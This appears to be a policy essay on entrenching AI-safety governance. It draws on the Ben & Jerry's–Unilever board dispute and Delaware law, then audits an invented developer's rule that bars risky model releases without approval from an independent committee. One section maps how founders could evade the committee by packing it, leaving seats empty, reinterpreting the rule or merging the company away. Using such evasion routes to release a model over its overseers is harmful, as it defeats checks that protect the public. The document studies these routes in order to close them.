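Both sides in the argument over AI governance can cite the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's as evidence. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies agreed that an independent board would protect its social mission.

The board had eleven seats. Unilever filled two of them, one with the chief executive. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and only they could remove one another. They could stop the chief executive from using the brand in ways they reasonably judged inconsistent with its "essential integrity". Unilever controlled finance and operations, chose the chief executive, and directed the staff through the chief executive.

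For two decades, Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board kept their quarrels private. The board later said that Unilever had dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 after the directors objected. Unilever also kept funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation after its ten-year obligation to donate expired, and by 2025 was giving it about $5 million a year.

The open break came in July 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. The directors wanted to end sales in Israeli-controlled territory beyond the country's 1967 borders. Against their wishes, the chief executive added a sentence to the announcement promising to stay in Israel. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and the licensee sued.

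Unilever settled in June 2022 by giving the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. Ben & Jerry's board sued a few days later, after the transfer had closed. The acquisition agreement stated that any breach would cause irreparable damage and entitled Ben & Jerry's to an injunction. But a federal judge refused one that August, finding that the board had not shown irreparable harm.

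A settlement that December led to further disputes. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million to human rights groups, then rejected the groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, selected. An arbitrator found Unilever's first rejection reasonable. The board sued again in November 2024, and in June 2025 Unilever cut off the foundation's funding, saying that its trustees had resisted basic oversight. Ben & Jerry's also accused Unilever of firing the brand's chief executive, David Stever, for supporting its activism (Fortune, 2026).

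In late 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands into The Magnum Ice Cream Company. That December Ben & Jerry's ousted Mittal as it set new term limits for directors, and most of the independent directors have since left. Term limits usually restrain the people in charge, but here the company used one to remove a director who was meant to act as a check on management.

One reading is that the owner gradually overcame the board's resistance. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, argues that companies with a social mission need legal protection, similar to a fiduciary duty, when a single parent owns them. The events support this, because Unilever controlled the money, the staff and the website, so it could act first and leave the directors to sue afterward.

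Fried and Reiter read the same story as a warning about the directors. They define "Ben & Jerry's risk" as the risk that overseers whom investors can't remove will hurt investors and defeat their own mission. The directors wanted to end the sales, but the licensee can now continue them for as long as he likes. Fried and Reiter count the 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman as a second example. In a shorter version of the paper for the Harvard Law School Forum, they predict that future companies will let a large majority of investors remove such overseers, as Anthropic's "kill switch" did at the time.

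Their evidence about the mission is good, but their evidence of harm to investors is weaker. Around the time of the announcement, Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value, but it also published disappointing results. A news report they cite linked the later departure of Unilever's chief executive partly to a failed acquisition. Fried also disclosed serving as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes, a possible conflict of interest that doesn't make the argument wrong.

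This history does not justify giving investors a kill switch. The directors had a broad mission and little power to carry it out. Fried and Reiter point out that the original priorities concerned issues such as sustainability and growth hormones in milk, and that the articles called for a "nonpartisan" mission. An independent person could have decided in a few weeks whether a boycott fell within the directors' authority. A ruling against the directors would have spared Unilever the dispute, while a ruling for them, backed by an enforceable veto, could have stopped the transfer to the licensee. An investors' kill switch would have settled the argument in Unilever's favor without anyone deciding whether the directors had the authority to boycott.

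### What the survivors share

Lists of survivors are misleading because failures are harder to find. Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg are famous partly because they prospered, and a founder is more likely to give a foundation a strong company than a failing one. Nobody knows how many mission boards collapsed within a few years. Any feature the survivors share may have been just as common among the failures, so each feature needs to be checked against designs that failed.

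**Control without personal gain.** Foundation directors cannot keep the company's profits for themselves, but neither could the Ben & Jerry's directors, who lost. Unlike the Ben & Jerry's board, Novo Nordisk's foundation has its own large income and does not depend on the company's managers for its budget. Overseers should therefore have no personal stake, but the body they serve should have money that the company cannot cut off.

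Hershey's trust and Britain's community interest companies both answer to an outside enforcer who is a public official. But Fisher's case shows that an enforcer may serve voters instead of the intended beneficiaries, and Weiss cites research suggesting that attorneys general often enforce charity law weakly because they lack resources. A drafter can reduce both problems by naming a second enforcer and stating whose interests count.

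**A duty is easier to enforce when it is narrow and clear.** Officials can check an asset lock against a valuation, whereas the Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever could not agree on what "social mission" covered. But a clear duty also needs an independent interpreter, because the Honduran one-term limit was clearer than most duties and was still evaded.

**A lawful way to change the rule.** Carlsberg's foundation lowered the shareholding it was required to keep when the company needed capital, and it remains in control. Mexico's ban on presidential re-election has lasted without any lawful way to change it, while Díaz used lawful changes to build a dictatorship. Allowing lawful change seems most useful where circumstances change, as they do in AI, and it is safest when the people who want the change cannot start the process themselves.

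A clause that requires notice of a change should also let the recipient delay the change, because notice is valuable only if the recipient has that power. Pennsylvania's attorney general could stop the Hershey sale because he heard about it in time, while the Ben & Jerry's directors could only sue after the transfer had closed. People in Niger had months of notice that President Tandja wanted to stay in office, but he stayed until the army removed him.

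### The price of making a rule hard to change

Entrenchment protects bad decisions along with good ones. The Hershey trustees, for example, may have been right to sell.

Strong overseers can also make capital more expensive. Suppose a startup wants to raise $1 billion and investors value it at $9 billion before the investment, so they would receive 10 percent of the company. If powerful overseers led investors to value it 20 percent lower, they would want 12.2 percent for the same money. Weiss thinks such costs could be prohibitive for an ordinary startup, and that investors might choose an easier company instead.

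The objection is weakest for leading AI developers, the companies that matter most here. Weiss concedes that founders with exceptional bargaining power can persuade investors to accept unusual terms, and notes that Anthropic's early funding rounds were at least ten times the typical size. A regulator should hesitate before requiring trustees at every small AI company, but a leading developer would find it harder to claim that it can't afford them.

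But none of the older institutions had to raise money on an AI developer's scale. Carlsberg's $6 billion share sale was large for a brewer, while Anthropic's offering and private sale in November 2026 raised nearly $120 billion. To keep a 25 percent stake through a sale of that size, a foundation would have to buy $30 billion of the new shares. Its power should therefore rest on a separate class of stock that new shares cannot dilute, as the powers of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust now do.

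## A worked audit of one constraint

Calder, an invented AI developer founded in 2023, has a strict-looking charter rule that bars it from releasing any model above a stated risk threshold without approval from an independent committee of three. An investor who wants to rely on this rule needs to know how the founders could get a dangerous model released anyway.

- The board has nine seats. The founders fill five and the investors fill four.
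- Founders hold 40 percent of the shareholder votes, staff 15 percent and investors 45 percent.
- Changing the charter takes two-thirds of the votes.
- The committee's members are directors who don't work for Calder. The board appoints and removes them by simple majority.

Calder is a Delaware corporation, like OpenAI and Anthropic, and otherwise follows the state's default rules.

### Counting the votes

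| Who votes together | Share of votes | Enough to amend the charter (66.7%)? | Enough for a merger or conversion (over 50%)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders and investors | 85% | Yes | Yes |
| Investors and staff | 60% | No | Yes, if the board proposes it |
| Founders and staff | 55% | No | Yes |

If each group votes as a block, staff have no influence over amendments. Founders and investors can pass one without staff, and neither group can pass one with only staff support. But the investors may split, and founders and staff, who together are 11.7 points short of two-thirds, need only about 26 percent of the investors' shares.

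Investors can't begin a charter amendment themselves. An amendment has to start with the board, as Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 242* explains, and the founders have a majority there. The two-thirds rule therefore gives the investors only a veto.

The last column matters because founders and staff could merge Calder into an empty company whose charter has no committee, much as Avatex tried to get rid of its own charter. The Delaware Code's *Merger, Consolidation or Conversion* requires only that the board and a majority of the outstanding shares approve a merger.

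A two-thirds rule may not prevent this. In 2024, the board of The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, wanted to convert it into a Nevada corporation with a different charter. The existing charter required two-thirds of the votes to amend or repeal certain articles, and the chief executive controlled about 49 percent of the votes. In *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk, Inc* (Fioravanti, 2024), a Delaware judge held that a simple majority was enough, because the two-thirds rule covered amendments and didn't mention conversions. Shareholders approved the move eight days later, according to Legal Dive.

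The investors could still sue Calder's directors for treating them unfairly. But Delaware's Supreme Court has since deferred to directors over a move to Nevada because the benefits to those in control were too speculative, according to Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles. A court might defer less to directors over a merger meant to remove a safety rule, though investors who expect to profit from removing the rule have little reason to sue.

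### The five routes under the original rule

| Route | Who must agree | Least time | Who would be told | Who could object | Cost to the founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Five directors and two-thirds of votes (founders plus investors) | A few days | Other shareholders, afterward | Investors, by refusing | Whatever the investors want in return |
| Replacement | Five directors and over half the votes (founders plus staff) | A few days | Other shareholders, afterward | Investors, in court | Legal fees and a quarrel with investors |
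| Reinterpretation | Five directors | One board meeting | The other four directors | The same four, who would lose 5–4 | A lawyer's opinion |
| Faithful agent | Five directors | One board meeting | The other four directors | The same four, who would lose 5–4 | Almost nothing |
| Delay | Nobody | Until two members leave | Nobody | The remaining member | Nothing |

Amendment and replacement can be this quick because the Delaware Code lets shareholders act by signing written consents, without a meeting or advance notice, unless the charter forbids it. Shareholders who did not sign hear about the action promptly afterward.

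The faithful agent route is the easiest for the founders to use at will. Suppose two of their five directors are founders and the other three are friends who don't work for Calder. The five can vote to replace the committee's members with the three friends, who meet the charter's definition of independent. The other four directors can't prevent this by staying away, since five of nine is a quorum. Delaware directors can't remove a colleague from the board itself, as another article on Mondaq explains, but Calder's directors can remove one from the committee.

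Delay takes longer but doesn't need a vote. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* sets a committee's quorum as a majority of the members then serving. If two members resign and the board leaves their seats empty, the third is a quorum and could approve a model alone. Someone could object that the charter promises a committee of three, but the founders' directors would be the first to rule on that objection.

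The two-thirds vote needed to amend Calder's rule hardly matters, because the founders can get around the rule more easily by replacing the committee, which they could do in an afternoon. Raising the charter threshold to nine-tenths would give staff a veto over amendments, but it wouldn't stop the founders from replacing the committee.

Nobody outside Calder could object. Making Calder a public benefit corporation wouldn't fix this, because the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* states that directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit.

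### The redrafted clause

This version uses features that have held elsewhere:

1. Calder may release a model above the threshold only if two of the committee's three members approve. Every model counts as above the threshold until the committee finds otherwise. Giving a model to anyone outside Calder counts as releasing it. The committee publishes each decision within 30 days.
2. Members may not be directors, employees or shareholders of Calder. The board appoints each for a single six-year term, and one term ends every two years. Only an outside arbitrator may remove a member, and only for serious misconduct or inability to serve. Refusing to approve a model is not misconduct.
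3. While any committee seat is empty, Calder may not release a model above the threshold.
4. Any change to this clause, including this paragraph, needs the consent of two committee members, two-thirds of all shareholder votes, and a majority of the founders', staff's and investors' shares, each counted separately. It may not apply to a model already in training.
5. Calder must publish any proposed change, with reasons, 90 days before shareholders vote or sign consents. It must name any new committee member 30 days before the appointment. An incomplete notice does not start the count.
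6. A named charity may enforce this clause in Delaware's Court of Chancery, and Calder must pay its reasonable legal and expert costs.
7. This clause continues to apply after any merger, consolidation, conversion, sale of assets or other transfer. Calder may not complete such a deal until the successor has adopted the clause.

Paragraph 2 excludes directors from the committee because a director removed from the board would also lose the committee seat, even if that seat were protected. Under Delaware law, the shareholders who elect a director can usually remove that director without giving a reason. The committee doesn't need directors, because a charter may give some of the board's powers to people who aren't directors.

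The charter has to state the separate counts in paragraph 4 explicitly. Delaware gives a class of shares its own vote when an amendment would harm that class's rights, but a safety committee isn't a right of any class. Once the charter requires the extra votes, the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation* prevents shareholders from removing that requirement with fewer votes. The notice period has no such automatic protection, so paragraph 4 also covers changes to the whole clause.

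All three classes could profit from a risky release, so their agreement alone would not be independent consent. The committee's approval supplies it.

Paragraphs 5 and 6 are based on OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General, under which an incomplete notice doesn't count and OpenAI's nonprofit pays for the state's outside experts. By contrast, the Delaware Department of Justice's public summary promises "advance notice" of significant governance changes at OpenAI without saying how many days. The California agreement also names a court for disputes and can end only if both sides consent in writing. Calder should sign a similar contract with its charity, which owns no shares and might otherwise struggle to enforce the charter.

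Paragraph 7 lists each kind of deal because Delaware judges read such clauses narrowly. The shareholders in *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp* (Veasey, 1998) won only because their clause mentioned mergers. In a 1992 case that Fioravanti discusses, a charter covering changes made by amendment "or otherwise" did not give shareholders a vote on a merger. The paragraph also needs to mention conversions, because Delaware automatically extends merger restrictions to them only for companies incorporated before August 2022, and Calder was incorporated too late to qualify.

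### The five routes after the redraft

| Route | Who must agree | Least time | Who would be told | Who could object | Cost to the founders | Still open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Five directors, two committee members, two-thirds of votes and most of each class | 90 days | The public | The committee, any class, the charity | Concessions to several groups | Yes, as the lawful route |
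| Replacement | The same, unless the successor adopts the clause | 90 days to drop the clause | The public | The same, and the charity can sue | The same | No longer a shortcut |
| Reinterpretation | Two committee members | One committee meeting | The public, within 30 days | The charity, in court | Persuading people they can't dismiss | Slightly |
| Faithful agent | Five directors, at two appointments | Two to four years, unless members leave early | The public | The charity, if a member breaks the independence rules | A long wait | Yes |
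| Delay | Five directors | Never helps them | The public | The committee and the charity | No releases above the threshold | No |

The founders can no longer benefit from an empty seat, because it now stops the launches they want. They also can't escape the clause through a merger with 55 percent of the votes. To amend it, they must persuade people they can't dismiss, and the amendment can't help a model they are already training. An amendment made this way would do well on the five questions for telling evasion from legitimate change.

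The easiest route is still the faithful agent, but it now takes years. The founders' directors choose each new member and need two friendly members for a majority. The next term ends within two years and the following one two years later, so they would wait two to four years, or less if a member resigned. Calder could let the charity reject candidates, which would slow them further. It would also make the charity worth capturing, so someone would have to check who appoints and funds its leaders.

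The table can't measure two other dangers. First, Calder might break the rule. The charity could ask a judge to stop a planned release, but if Calder had already published the model's weights, no court could recall every copy. Second, the committee could approve a bad model under pressure, for example if Calder's main supplier of computing power threatened to cut it off.

### What the redraft costs

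Suppose a committee member dies the same week criminals begin exploiting a weakness in Calder's current model. Calder has a repaired version that everyone agrees is safer, but it still scores above the threshold, so Calder can't release it while the seat is empty. Filling the seat takes at least 30 days. Under the old charter, founders and investors could have rewritten the rule within days. Now a rewrite takes at least 90 days, and by then a new member should be in place.

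Calder could reduce this drawback with a narrow exception that lets the two remaining members, if both agree, approve a repair to a model already in use. The founders would be tempted to describe ordinary launches as repairs, but the exception is probably worth that risk because both members, whom the founders can't dismiss, would have to accept the description.

Ordinary delays cost money too. If a harmless new model would earn $2 million a day, a 30-day vacancy would cost $60 million and a 90-day wait to correct a badly written clause would cost $180 million. Calder should recruit successors well before terms end, but it can't plan for deaths and sudden resignations.

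One class can also block a sensible change. Under the old charter, blocking an amendment took just over a third of all votes. Now half of the staff's shares, or 7.5 percent of the total, are enough. Staff might use this veto to protect the committee, or to demand a better share plan in return for their votes. Similarly, until the late 1800s, most American states required every shareholder to agree to a merger, which let small holders demand payment for their consent. The states gradually moved to majority rule.

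These burdens seem acceptable for a company whose models could cause a catastrophe, but they would be hard to justify for a small developer whose chatbot could at worst cause embarrassment.

### Warning signs after adoption

The numbers below are judgments, and a single sign may have an innocent explanation. Each one is a reason to ask Calder a question.

- A committee seat has been empty for more than 60 days.
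- The committee has decided on ten models and has not refused or delayed any.
- Three models in a row have scored within 5 percent of the threshold, all just below it.
- Calder has changed its risk test less than 60 days before a launch.
- People outside Calder are using a model for which the committee has published no decision.
- A former committee member has taken a job at Calder within two years of leaving.
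- The number of full-time staff who run the risk tests has fallen by a quarter within a year.
- Calder has filed papers to merge, convert or move to another state.
- Founders or investors have bought more than half of the shares in the staff class.
- Calder has paid the charity's costs late, or a founder has become one of its main donors.

A committee that never refuses anything may be weak, or the company may be bringing it only safe models. Outsiders can't tell which if the committee's work is secret. In October 2025, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the OpenAI nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The safety committee's two requests for a delay became public only later, in court testimony. Calder's committee would have to publish such decisions within 30 days.

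A refusal by management is weaker evidence about the committee's power. In September 2026, OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model, saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI presented this as the company's own choice, so it doesn't show that the committee could have stopped a launch that management wanted.

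The sign about testing staff uses a headcount because people can argue about whether a team still exists. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes such a dispute. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team, which assessed catastrophic risks, remained. If OpenAI had published how many people worked full-time on those assessments in June and in August, readers could have judged for themselves.
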